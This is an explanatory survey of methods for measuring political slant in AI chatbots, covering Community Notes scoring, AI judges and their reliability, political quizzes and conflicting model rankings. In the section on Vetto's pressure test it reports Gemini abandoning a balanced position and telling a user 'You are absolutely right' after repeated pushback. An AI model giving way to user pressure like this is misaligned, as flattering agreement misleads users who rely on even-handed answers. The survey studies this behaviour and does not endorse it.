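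OvertonScore can distinguish between people whom a two-sided test would group together. A carbon tax opponent who thinks warming is a hoax and one who wants to ban coal would fall into different groups, and an answer would have to satisfy both. But the score doesn't penalize an answer for adding viewpoints. Stray and colleagues object that an extra perspective can annoy other readers and make the answer tedious, both of which would lower its approval.

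*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring validity alongside coverage. Validity is the share of the viewpoints in an answer that people support. An answer that included all six viewpoints on gun control and three invented by the model would have a coverage of 6/6 but a validity of 6/9. Measuring both would stop a model from raising its score by adding viewpoints that nobody holds. It would not exclude popular falsehoods, because many people support them, and *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* warns that a badly drawn Overton window can lead to false balance.

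### How Community Notes finds agreement

The best-known system for rewarding approval across political lines is Community Notes, which began on Twitter (now X) as Birdwatch. Users write short notes to correct or add context to posts, other users rate the notes, and an algorithm decides which ones everybody sees. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, predict each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful, as a sum:

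rating = μ + user term + note term + (user's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Here μ is users' general tendency to call notes helpful, and the user term is how generous a particular user is. The product is positive when the user and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite ways. The note term is the approval that remains after the model accounts for the other three terms. The program estimates every number from the ratings alone. As *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains, it isn't given labels for who is liberal or conservative, and it learns whichever viewpoints best explain how people vote.

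Suppose 80 users have a viewpoint of −1 and 20 have a viewpoint of +1. Let μ be 0.2 and all the user terms 0. Three notes get these ratings:

| Note | Helpful, according to the 80 | Helpful, according to the 20 | Helpful, according to all 100 | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0.3 |
| Y | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.5 |
| Z | 100% | 60% | 92% | 0.6 |

For X, the model sets the note's viewpoint at −0.5. It predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for the larger camp and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for the smaller one, and both predictions match the actual ratings. A simple vote would put X ahead of Y, but the algorithm publishes Y and rejects X because it requires a note term of at least 0.40.

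The real program also penalises large terms, and it penalises the note term five times as heavily as the viewpoint terms. It therefore explains as much of the voting as it can by viewpoint and uses the note term only for the rest.

Community Notes rewards broad approval but, unlike maximum equal approval, doesn't require it to be equal. In this simple case, the note term depends on the midpoint between the two camps' approval, so Z, with 100% and 60%, scores higher than Y, with 70% and 70%. Stray and colleagues' rule of maximum equal approval would choose Y, because neither note has higher approval in both camps and Y's approval is equal. In a survey of Twitter users, nearly 80% of Democrats but only about half of Republicans found the notes chosen by Community Notes helpful. Republicans still preferred them to notes chosen in simpler ways, by about ten percentage points.

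The survey also bears on whether approval across political lines favours the truth. People who saw notes chosen by the algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note, while notes chosen by a large majority vote reduced agreement by 22%. A later survey with new notes and a lower threshold for including them found a reduction of 26%. These results are encouraging for Stray and colleagues' hypothesis. But the researchers measured whether notes changed readers' minds about posts that contributors had already flagged, so a persuasive but wrong note would have counted as a success.

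*Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that Community Notes still places all users on a single axis. This is a weakness on issues that divide people in some other way. If the 30% in each camp who disliked note Y all lived in the countryside, the algorithm would still publish the note. Stray and colleagues avoid this problem by asking about each issue separately, but they have to choose the sides themselves.

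Ratings are the scarcest input. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), the penalty on the note term has the same effect as starting every note with about nine ratings of zero. Of 529,847 notes waiting for more ratings, 33.7% would eventually qualify if people kept rating them as they had so far. A note can wait for ratings because it stays attached to a post that thousands of people may see, but a chatbot usually writes a summary for one person, who reads it once. Its developer would therefore have to predict how each side would have rated the summary.

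## Can an AI judge replace human judges of neutrality?

A developer who can't survey readers about every summary can use an AI judge to estimate their answers. The judge can score thousands of summaries in the time a person takes to read a few.

### How a judge is set up

The simplest AI judge is a model given a single instruction. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) used this method to measure slant in American television news. It gave GPT-4o transcripts of about 800 words and asked for a score from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative), with 50 as neutral, and an explanation in fewer than 30 words. The instruction doesn't define "liberal", "conservative" or "neutral", so the judge relies on whatever meanings it learned in training.

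In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) gave their judge far more guidance. They wrote 61 invented violations of international law, such as war crimes, and asked seven models about each one twice, swapping the attacking country and its target. Claude Opus 4.5 then compared the two answers on five criteria: loaded wording, how serious the harm sounds, depth of argument, legal standards and who gets the blame. It scored each criterion from 0 (no inconsistency) to 3 (significant inconsistency), for a total between 0 and 15. It also quoted both answers as evidence and named the country that any difference favoured. Because a judge's verdict can depend on which answer it reads first, Abboud and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the totals.

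A tester can also compute the score from the probability the judge assigns to each possible verdict, which distinguishes a doubtful pass from a confident one. The tester then picks a threshold for passing. Anthropic's test of even-handedness uses this method with Claude as the judge. Anthropic could not get these probabilities from GPT-5, so it used GPT-5's written verdicts instead and could not match the two judges' thresholds exactly.

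Some testers, including OpenAI, check whether the judge gives good scores to reference answers that experts consider good. For news summaries, the judge's access to the source articles matters even more. Fu and colleagues showed their judges both the model's comment and the facts the model had been given, so the judges could notice omissions.

Even an AI judge can be too expensive to use on a large dataset. Dutta and colleagues had 3.5 million transcript segments, so they had GPT-4o score about 86,000 and trained a small neural network on those scores to rate the rest. The network matched human ratings about as well as GPT-4o did. Reward models are trained similarly, but usually on human judgments.

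### Two judges can agree and both be wrong

A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results, for example when two judges score the same text alike. It has validity if it captures what it is meant to capture. Suppose two judges both see every summary as three points further left than it is, on a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right):

| Summary | Actual slant | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
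| P | −2 | −5 | −5 |
| Q | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| R | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| S | +6 | +3 | +3 |

The judges agree perfectly, but they rate the neutral summary Q as left-leaning and give R, which favours the right, a perfect score for neutrality. Their scores still have a correlation of exactly 1 with the actual slant, because correlation measures only whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. A high correlation with human ratings therefore can't show that a judge correctly identifies neutral summaries.

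Most of Anthropic's evidence for its judge concerns reliability. When judging whether a pair of answers was even-handed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 92% of the time and with Claude Opus 4.1 94%. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with one another only 85% of the time.

These percentages look higher than they are because most pairs pass. The six models in the main test had an average pass rate of about 90%. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on

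0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance the graders achieved. For the two AI judges, it would be (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human graders' 85% would come out at only 0.17, though their pass rate may have been different, which would change the result.

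The judges also gave the six models similar overall scores for even-handedness. The correlation was above 0.99 between the two Claude judges and 0.86 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The correlations were lower for acknowledging opposing views (0.89 and 0.76). With only six models, one unusual model can change a correlation a great deal.

Anthropic also had GPT-5 judge the answers to 250 prompts, using the same written criteria as Claude. The two judges differed most on Llama 4, because GPT-5 was more lenient than Claude about vague answers and about pairs in which one answer was clearly more persuasive.

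Language models agree with each other more than people do, which helps when testing for small changes between two versions of a chatbot, since inconsistent grading would hide them. But the models learn from much of the same text, so they may share mistakes. People may disagree because they are careless or because their politics differ, and Anthropic's figure can't distinguish between the two. A tester could do so by recording each grader's politics. If conservatives and liberals fail different pairs, their disagreement is information about how the public sees the model, which is lost when a judge always returns one confident verdict.

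AI judges from different companies can also disagree about how much bias there is while agreeing on where it is. Amayuelas and colleagues had three judges grade the same pairs of passages for and against various positions. One judge rated 85.9% of the pairs even-handed and another 97.2%, so the stricter judge failed five times as many. For all three, the failures were concentrated in the same topics and favoured the same side. A score such as "97% even-handed" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which judge gave it.

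### Judges on texts with a known slant

A direct way to test a judge's validity is to give it texts whose slant is already known. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) did this with one clearly left-leaning, one clearly right-leaning and one balanced response. It used Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges to represent the right, left and centre, respectively, of the models it had tested. Its scale runs from −100 (completely right) to +100 (completely left).

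| Control text | Average score | Spread between judges (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | +50.1 | 7.76 |
| Balanced | +15.5 | 1.59 |
| Right-leaning | −62.3 | 10.57 |

The judges easily told the three texts apart, but they placed the balanced one well to the left of zero. Their agreement was not proof of accuracy, because they agreed most closely on that text, where their scores were furthest from the expected answer.

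The fault may lie with the method rather than the judges. The judges rated ten values, five liberal and five conservative, and a formula combined the ratings into a score for political position. One of the values is "nuanced pragmatism", which a balanced text is almost bound to show. If the formula counts it as liberal, a balanced text will score left of zero whoever judges it. Khetan and Khetan also used only one text of each kind, and decided for themselves that the middle one was balanced.

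Their main result depends heavily on this offset. Seven of the eight models they tested had average scores between +25 and +39, which looks like a strong lean to the left. If a balanced text scores +15.5, that lean shrinks to between about 9 and 23 points. Grok's average moves from −8, which is nearly neutral, to −23, about as far from the centre as the most left-leaning model. This correction assumes that the judges are off by the same amount all along the scale.

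*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, in which 26 models read the headlines and opening paragraphs of about 1,000 real news articles from late 2025 and sorted the articles into seven categories from far left (−3) to far right (+3). The paper compares the results with labels from Ground News, a news aggregator that combines ratings by AllSides and other companies.

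| Ground News label | Labelled correctly by the models | Average size of error, in categories |
|---|---|---|
| Far left | 19.2% | 1.30 |
| Left | 42.4% | 1.00 |
| Centre | 47.6% | 0.69 |
| Right | 25.5% | 1.60 |
| Far right | 2.1% | 1.88 |

The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, with an average error of 0.26 categories to the left. They also recognised far-left articles about nine times as often as far-right ones.

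These findings, including the gap between 19% and 2%, may come from a general tendency to avoid extreme labels combined with a modest shift to the left. No category lies beyond far right, so every error on a far-right article is towards the left. The models' average label for these articles was 3 − 1.88 = +1.12, or roughly "lean right". For far-left articles it was −3 + 1.30 = −1.70, close to "left". A judge that pulled extreme articles about 1.6 categories towards the centre and also placed every article 0.3 categories too far left would produce almost exactly these averages.

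The labels are also doubtful because, as Sakhawat and colleagues acknowledge, they describe outlets rather than individual articles. If a far-right website publishes a plain report of a flood, the test marks a model wrong for correctly calling the report neutral.

### Hiding who the text is about

A judge that can detect bias might still score it more leniently when it favours certain sides. To check for this, Abboud and colleagues hid the countries' names in a subset of the prompts and answers and had Claude score them again. Agreement between the two sets of scores was 0.97, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.99 when Claude rescored the same pairs with the names visible.

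Hiding the names did lower the scores for countries in conflict or political tension, such as Russia and Ukraine, by 0.20 points more than for fictional countries. Abboud and colleagues found that the tested models treated real rivals less evenly than fictional or uncontroversial countries by 0.50 to 2.11 points. The 0.20-point difference is small compared with that gap for most models, but for the model with the smallest gap, the judge's reaction to the names might account for a good part of it.

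Parties' identities are harder to hide in domestic politics. A tester could replace "Democrats" and "Republicans" with "Party A" and "Party B", but any judge would recognize the Democrats as the party that wanted stricter gun laws.

To get a baseline, Abboud and colleagues also reworded the opening sentence of a prompt without swapping the countries. The judge still reported inconsistencies between the two answers, mostly in depth of argument. Swapping rival countries added 1.24 points to this baseline, and swapping the control countries added 0.57. Any two long answers differ somehow, so even a perfectly fair model would not score zero, and a tester needs a baseline like this to interpret the total.

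### How closely judges match people

Nobody knows the true slant of most texts, so researchers usually compare AI judges with human raters. Dutta and colleagues had three trained research assistants rate 250 segments of television news, then compared their average ratings with the scores of five AI models. Each model's scores accounted for between 75% and 84% of the variation in the human ratings (R² of 0.75 to 0.84). GPT-4o agreed with individual raters about as well as they agreed with each other (kappa of 0.87 versus 0.88). It did no worse on programmes broadcast after its training data ended, so its agreement with the raters didn't depend on remembering what people had written about the programmes.

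GPT-4o's scores track human ratings much more closely than those of an older method, which counts phrases that Democrats or Republicans in Congress use more often than their opponents. On the same segments, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the human ratings, compared with 0.23 for the older method.

The result for chatbots is much weaker. On Fu and colleagues' 100 chatbot comments, the correlation of 0.626 between AI judges and human raters corresponds to an R² of about 0.39. The two studies differed in several ways:

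| | Television news | Chatbot comments |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each text | About 800 words | At most 200 words |
| Choice of texts | Spread evenly from very liberal to very conservative | Taken from the condition where the AI judges agreed least |
| Human raters | Three trained research assistants | Three volunteers from the researchers' lab, shown three examples |

The choice of texts alone could produce much of the difference. R² is roughly 1 minus the variance of the judge's errors divided by the variance of the human ratings. If a judge is typically off by 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100 and the human ratings have a standard deviation of 25, R² is 1 − 100/625 = 0.84. If the texts are more alike and the standard deviation is 12, the same errors give an R² of 1 − 100/144 = 0.31.

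Dutta and colleagues chose segments from across the whole range, including Sean Hannity and Rachel Maddow, so their sample was a good test of whether a judge can tell a conservative programme from a liberal one. A developer checking news summaries needs to distinguish texts that are all fairly close to neutral, where a 10-point error could reverse the verdict. The chatbot comments are probably the better guide to that task, though they were chosen to be hard.

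An AI judge can also do well overall and still make one-sided errors. The research assistants noted which segments criticised or supported each party, and GPT-4o did the same. It missed 39% of the segments in which most of the assistants found criticism of Republican views, but only 25% of those with criticism of Democratic views. It missed 38% of the support for Democratic views and 21% of the support for Republican ones. So GPT-4o was more likely to overlook rhetoric that helped the Democrats. This sample is too small to establish a general tendency, but a developer who looked only at the R² of 0.83 would not see the imbalance.

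The five models also used the scale differently. Compared with GPT-4o, Grok gave more extreme scores, Gemini gave scores closer to the centre and Llama gave scores slightly further to the left. The main comparisons between television stations had the same results with all five models. But if a developer counts any summary scored between 45 and 55 as neutral, switching the judge from Grok to Gemini could raise the number of neutral summaries even if the summaries stay the same.

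Abboud and colleagues compared their AI judges with people on 50 pairs of answers. The two human annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.75. Claude agreed with them at 0.50, and a second judge, the Chinese model GLM-4.7, at 0.33. Half of the pairs were chosen because they were likely to cause disagreement. On the other half, chosen at random, the kappa was 0.69 for Claude and 0.81 for the humans. GLM-4.7 gave scores 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than Claude's but ranked the seven models in almost the same order. Abboud and colleagues advise using such scores to compare models, not to settle individual cases.

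### Can a model apply Wikipedia's rule?

Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy offers a different standard, which editors have applied to hundreds of thousands of sentences. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could apply the policy's rules on biased wording. They showed three models sentences that editors had flagged as biased and an equal number that editors had already corrected.

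The best combination of model and instructions correctly classified 64% of sentences as biased or neutral, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the models the text of Wikipedia's policy made no significant difference. ChatGPT 3.5 called far too many sentences biased, Mistral Medium called too few biased, and GPT-4 erred about equally in both directions.

The models relied heavily on strongly worded adjectives and nouns in their judgments. One sentence reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite for opposing armed guards in schools while his own children had armed protection. GPT-4 flagged the sentence for loaded language, although it only described what the advertisement said. News summaries often report accusations like this, and a judge that made the same mistake would penalise a summary for quoting a politician accurately.

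All three models are now far out of date, and the most capable of them did best, so current models may do considerably better. The task is also hard for people. In an earlier study, crowdworkers picked out the biased word in a Wikipedia sentence only 37% of the time. Each label also came from a single editor, and other editors might disagree with it.

GPT-4 did better at rewriting biased sentences. It removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but the editors had removed only 37% of the words it took out. Editors changed about four words per sentence and mostly deleted, while GPT-4 changed about 14 and mostly added. In a caption about "the noted photographer Mathew Brady", the editor deleted "noted". One of GPT-4's versions replaced it with a clause saying that Brady was widely recognised for his contributions to photography, which is no more neutral than the original.

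The editors' own corrections served as the standard, so no editors rated the rewrites. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked 147 Americans to compare GPT-4's rewrites with the editors', without saying which was which. The participants chose GPT-4's as more neutral about 70% of the time and as more fluent about 61% of the time. GPT-4 had also improved grammar and style, and people may have mistaken smoother writing for neutrality.

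Sometimes, though, GPT-4's edit was easier to defend than the human editor's. An article said that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions. The editor changed this to "treats", which sounds even more certain, while GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat". GPT-4's version is an error by the editors' standard, though most readers would probably consider it an improvement. A developer who wants to replace human judges with an AI has to decide which people's judgments it should predict, because a judge that predicted readers' preferences perfectly would often be wrong about what Wikipedia's editors would do.

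### Should a model grade its own politics?

Anthropic used Claude to grade Claude, and OpenAI used GPT-5 to grade GPT-5. One objection is that a company shouldn't grade its own work. Another is that a model can miss a slant in its own writing because the same error affects its grading. Suppose a model has learned to treat a position two points left of centre as neutral. If it is asked for a neutral summary, it will write one at −2. If it is then asked to grade that summary, it will measure the slant from −2 instead of from the centre, and give a score of zero.

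The simplest remedy for a judge that favours its own model is to use an outside judge. Abboud and colleagues used Claude as the judge and tested no Anthropic models, so it never scored its own family. Anthropic reran part of its test with GPT-5 as the judge. Amayuelas and colleagues compared three candidate judges and picked the one that showed the least bias when grading itself. These steps help against favouritism towards a particular model, but not against errors shared across the industry. In *PoliticsBench*, judges from three rival companies all rated the balanced text as left-leaning.

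Panels have the same limit. If three judges place a text 5, 2 and 2 points too far left, their average is still 3 points off. Adding judges with opposite errors would help, and Khetan and Khetan chose judges with different politics. But a model's politics may be a poor guide to its errors as a judge. Sakhawat and colleagues also gave their 26 models political questionnaires, and found that a model's answers on economics did not predict its mistakes in labelling economic news. A model with right-wing answers might therefore not balance a panel that reads articles as more left-wing than they are.

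Fu and colleagues try to avoid the problem by looking only at changes in a judge's scores, which removes any error the judge makes in both scores. Their three judges agreed closely about comments written without information about the user, with rank correlations of at least 0.91. But one pair of judges had a correlation of only 0.38 on how much the scores shifted when the model knew both the user's group and opinion. Subtracting the scores removed what the judges had in common and left a smaller quantity on which they often differed.

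Checking a sample of scores against human ratings is the most informative remedy, because it can reveal an error that all the AI judges share. Suppose a judge gives 10,000 summaries an average slant of −1.0, and the developer has people rate 200 of them chosen at random. On those 200, the judge's average is −1.1 and the people's is −0.2, so the judge scores texts 0.9 points too far left on average. The corrected average for all 10,000 is −1.0 + 0.9 = −0.1. If the gap between judge and people has a standard deviation of 2 points across summaries, the correction has a standard error of 2/√200, or about 0.14, so 200 ratings are enough to correct an average but far too few to correct the score of any single summary.

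Dutta and colleagues used a more elaborate version to check which kinds of rhetoric go with a liberal or conservative score. After they corrected GPT-4o's labels using the 250 human-rated segments, praise, criticism and blame of each party still had their expected effects, but a weak link between inflammatory language and conservative scores disappeared.

A politically lopsided sample will distort the correction, just as it distorts an average of human ratings. A developer could instead collect a sample from each side and correct the judge twice, once to predict the left's ratings and once to predict the right's. This would estimate the two approval scores that Stray and colleagues' measure requires. The developer would have to collect a few hundred human ratings from each side, and do so again whenever the model, the judge or the news changes enough to make the old ratings unreliable.

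## Do the different measures agree about the same models?

If surveys, AI judges and counts of arguments all measure neutrality, their scores may differ, but they should rank the same models in roughly the same order. Two tests from the summer of 2026 produced conflicting rankings. OpenAI's model was the most one-sided of six in one test and the most balanced of six in the other.

### Answers in thirty words

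In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) tested six models for *The Washington Post* in June. The 30 questions came from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's survey, *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*. The system prompt set a limit of 30 words per answer and a ninth-grade reading level. Schaul read each answer and marked whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

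GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers (93% in the *Post*'s chart, which appears in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*). The other models gave only left-leaning arguments less often than GPT-5.5: 70% of the time for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya (which the right-wing social network Gab markets as conservative), 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. There were 30 questions, so Claude gave just one more left-only answer than Grok. Grok also gave the most right-leaning answers, so Claude would rank above Grok for how often it gave both sides.

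Schaul asked every question five times, and the shares stayed fairly stable. But the scoring produced an odd result on the question of whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Only Gemini offered an argument for conquest, so it counted as balanced, while a model that simply opposed conquest counted as left-leaning.

OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that Claude usually has more space for context. A replication, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, supports that objection. It removed Schaul's instructions in stages, then dropped "fringe" questions by keeping only those where at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one.

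| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only answers |
|---|---|---|
| Schaul's instructions | about 80% | 38% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No system prompt at all | 34% | 9% |
| No system prompt, no fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

None of the instructions mentioned politics. One of them, "Do not give the essay a title", may have affected the results because people expect an essay to argue for something, but the effect was within the margin of error.

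The short answers are still somewhat informative, because the 30-word limit doesn't force a model to be one-sided. Gemini fitted both sides into that space. Schaul's test measures what a model leaves out when space is tight, which is relevant to a two-line news summary but a poor guide to how the model behaves in a long conversation.

### 148,000 texts about Sweden

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, tested six models before Sweden's September 2026 election. The team, led from Chalmers University of Technology, took 97 policy proposals from three Swedish online voting guides and added ten of its own. It paired each proposal with each of 77 writing tasks, such as a news article, a speech or a LinkedIn post. Each pairing had three versions: one supposedly neutral, one calling the proposal a good idea and one calling it a bad idea. That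 made 24,717 Swedish prompts per model, or 148,302 in total.

Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the texts into six categories, from "only pro" through "neutral/ambivalent" to "only con", plus refusals. The team has not yet finished checking its labels against human ones. The table shows how many of the 107 issues had at least half of a model's texts in one category when the prompt was neutral:

| Model | Mostly balanced texts | Mostly texts giving only the case in favour |
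|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 77 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 |

No model wrote mostly against any proposal. Political leanings are unlikely to explain this, because some of the proposals have opposing aims. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour), the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 for introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 for repealing the Gender Recognition Act. The wording of the prompts is a likelier cause. Bruinsma and colleagues' example of a neutral prompt is a request for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already invites a case in favour. GPT's high count may therefore show that it adds the other side even when the prompt suggests only one.

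Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender. It scored +1.22 on making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, while the other models averaged −0.03. It also favoured prison sentences for children more strongly (+1.40 compared with +0.63). Some of this may reflect Grok's tendency to argue for whatever the prompt proposes. Its score of −0.46 on a third legal gender is better evidence of a political difference, because there it argued against the proposal.

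### The middle of eight parties

Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports Bruinsma's view that the six models tend to land "somewhere towards the middle" of Swedish politics. The middle is harder to locate in Sweden than in a two-party country, because Sweden has eight parties in parliament and they line up differently on different issues.

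On a third legal gender, the Left Party, the Greens and the Centre Party were strongly in favour (+2). The Liberals were mildly against (−1). The Social Democrats were strongly against (−2), as were the Moderates, the Christian Democrats and the nationalist Sweden Democrats. The middle could be any of these:

| Definition of the middle | Position | Distance from Grok (−0.46) | Distance from the other models' average (+0.83) |
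|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the scale | 0 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| Average of the eight parties | −0.38 | 0.08 | 1.20 |
| Median party | −1.5 | 1.04 | 2.33 |

Grok was nearer the middle on all three definitions. It deviated from the other models, but that does not mean it deviated from Swedish politics. Its individual texts were not all moderate, since 11 gave only the case for a third legal gender and 20 gave only the case against.

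Across the 97 issues with known party positions, all six models came out closest to the Social Democrats. But the voting guides record each party's position as −2, −1, +1 or +2, never 0. A model that writes perfectly balanced texts and scores 0 on every issue will be 1 point away from a party that always answers mildly and 2 points away from a party that always answers strongly. It will look closest to whichever party chose "strongly" least often, whatever that party believes. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant after Bruinsma and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

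A single left–right scale can't describe an AI model's politics well. A Danish study, described in University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), gave chatbots statements from Denmark's candidate tests and placed their answers on two scales, one economic and one running from libertarian to authoritarian. A model can be in the middle of one scale and far from the middle of the other.

### Political quizzes

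The Political Compass, the quiz researchers most often give to language models, also uses an economic and a social scale. According to *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), the quiz has 62 propositions on subjects from the economy to sex, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives a position on each scale, from −10 to +10.

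The quiz's owners don't publish the weights. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) worked them out by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website. They found that 18 propositions affect only the economic score, 43 affect only the social score, and one affects neither.

Researchers have often treated zero on such quizzes as neutral. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), for instance, compared 24 models with "politically neutral 0 values" and found an average of −3.69 on the economic scale, left of centre. But several very different respondents can score zero:

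- someone who holds moderate views on every issue
- someone who wants to nationalise the banks and abolish welfare, if the two answers cancel out
- a program that picks answers at random, on average

Debevc and colleagues tested eight open models in 14 languages and concluded that the smallest probably scored near zero because they barely responded to the propositions. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) found that models that had been through only the first stage of training looked centrist on quizzes but leaned slightly left on three other measures. Rozado similarly suggested that these models' incoherent answers had added noise to the quiz results.

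The zero also depends on which propositions the quiz includes. If ten radical left-wing propositions replaced ten moderate ones, fewer people would agree with them, and the same people would score further to the right. Debevc and colleagues note that the quiz has hardly changed since 2001 and that its zero need not match average opinion in any country. A zero set at average opinion would still be a political position.

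The form of the quiz affects the result too. A model that always picks the first option scores about 4.4 points towards authoritarian when the options are in their usual order. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) cites earlier work in which models' answers flipped under forced choice and changed again after small rewordings.

In autumn 2025, Brookings gave seven chatbots both the Political Compass and the Pew Research Center's Political Typology Quiz. The researchers asked for each chatbot's preferences and pressed it up to five times if it refused. Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass since an earlier test, but the Pew quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept refusing, so Brookings could not place them on either quiz.

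Arya scored furthest right on the Political Compass, and the Pew quiz put it in its most right-wing group, "faith and flag conservative". But in Schaul's test about eight months later, half of Arya's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. Gab may have changed the model in between, but the tasks were also different, since the first two tests had Arya pick options and Schaul's had it write arguments. Even when picking options, Arya was inconsistent, and it gave a different answer to 42.5% of the quiz questions when the researchers repeated them.

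### Seven rankings of four companies

Most comparisons include Google, Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI, as does one by Vetto, an AI evaluation company. Vetto had a language model play opinionated users who pressured each chatbot over 26 to 30 messages. Four AI judges then checked, among other things, whether the chatbot kept its position and declined to take sides.

The table ranks the four companies' models from 1 (most neutral) to 4. The model versions differ from row to row, so the comparison is only suggestive.

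| Test and date | What improves the ranking | Google | Anthropic | xAI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rozado, March 2025 | Less lean on four measures combined | 4 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 2 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 1 (Grok Beta) | 3 (GPT-4o) |
| Polarization Research Lab, May 2025 | Less slant in the eyes of Americans | 1 (several models) | 2 (several models) | 3 (several models) | 4 (several models) |
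| Anthropic, November 2025 | Equal help for opposing requests | 1 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, 97%) | 3 (Claude Opus 4.1, 95%) | 2 (Grok 4, 96%) | 4 (GPT-5, 89%) |
| Stray and colleagues, May 2026 | Smaller gap in approval between the sides | 3 (Gemini 3 Flash, 0.07) | 2 (Claude Opus 4.6, 0.06) | 1 (Grok 4.1, 0.01) | 4 (GPT 5.4, 0.12) |
| Schaul, June 2026 | Fewer left-only answers | 1 (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 7%) | 3 (Claude Opus 4.8, 43%) | 2 (Grok 4.3, 40%) | 4 (GPT-5.5, 80%) |
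| Vetto, 2026 | More criteria met under pressure | 4 (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 30%) | 2 (Claude Opus 4.8, 57%) | 1 (Grok 4.3, 72%) | 3 (GPT-5.5, 34%) |
| Bruinsma and colleagues, July–August 2026 | More issues with mostly balanced texts | 2 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, 43) | 3 (Claude Sonnet 4.6, 31) | 4 (Grok 4.3, 9) | 1 (GPT Chat Latest, 77) |

OpenAI's own test is missing because it covered only OpenAI's models.

Kendall's W measures how well several rankings agree, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). It is about 0.18 for these seven rankings, compared with an average of 0.14 for seven random ones. The low figure doesn't prove that the measures capture different things, because the models changed between tests. Individual conflicts between the rankings are more informative.

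### Where the conflicts come from

Schaul and Vetto tested the same four model versions. Grok, Claude and GPT rank in the same order in both tests, but Gemini ranks first in Schaul's and last in Vetto's. The main difference is in the prompts. Schaul asked single questions, while Vetto's simulated users argued back. Gemini kept its position in only 4% of Vetto's tests. In one conversation, it first told a Democratic nurse that both parties could point to different economic figures, but by the twelfth message it was telling her "You are absolutely right". The two tests roughly agree about Gemini where they score roughly the same thing. When Vetto's users asked it to compare policies, it gave them similar depth 85% of the time, close to the other models' 87% to 96%.

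Stray and colleagues rank the models in exactly the opposite order from Bruinsma and colleagues. Grok comes first in Stray and colleagues' ranking and last in Bruinsma and colleagues', largely because the two teams scored different things. In the first study, liberals approved more of Grok's answers on abortion and universal basic income, while conservatives approved more of its answers on deportation and taxing the wealthy. These opposite leans cancelled out in the average. Bruinsma and colleagues counted balanced texts, so one-sided texts in opposite directions could not cancel out.

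GPT comes last in four rankings and first in the Swedish one. Schaul's instructions explain part of the conflict, since removing them cut GPT-5.5's left-only answers on the same questions from about 80% to 34%. The definition of slant explains more of it. When the replication had two AI judges rescore the 95 answers to the non-fringe questions, only 16% gave just the left-leaning side, but 73% showed at least some preference for it. A model that presents both sides and then favours one will do well on a count of balanced texts and badly in a survey of people on the other side. That would fit GPT's Swedish result and its US approval gap, though the two studies used different versions of GPT.

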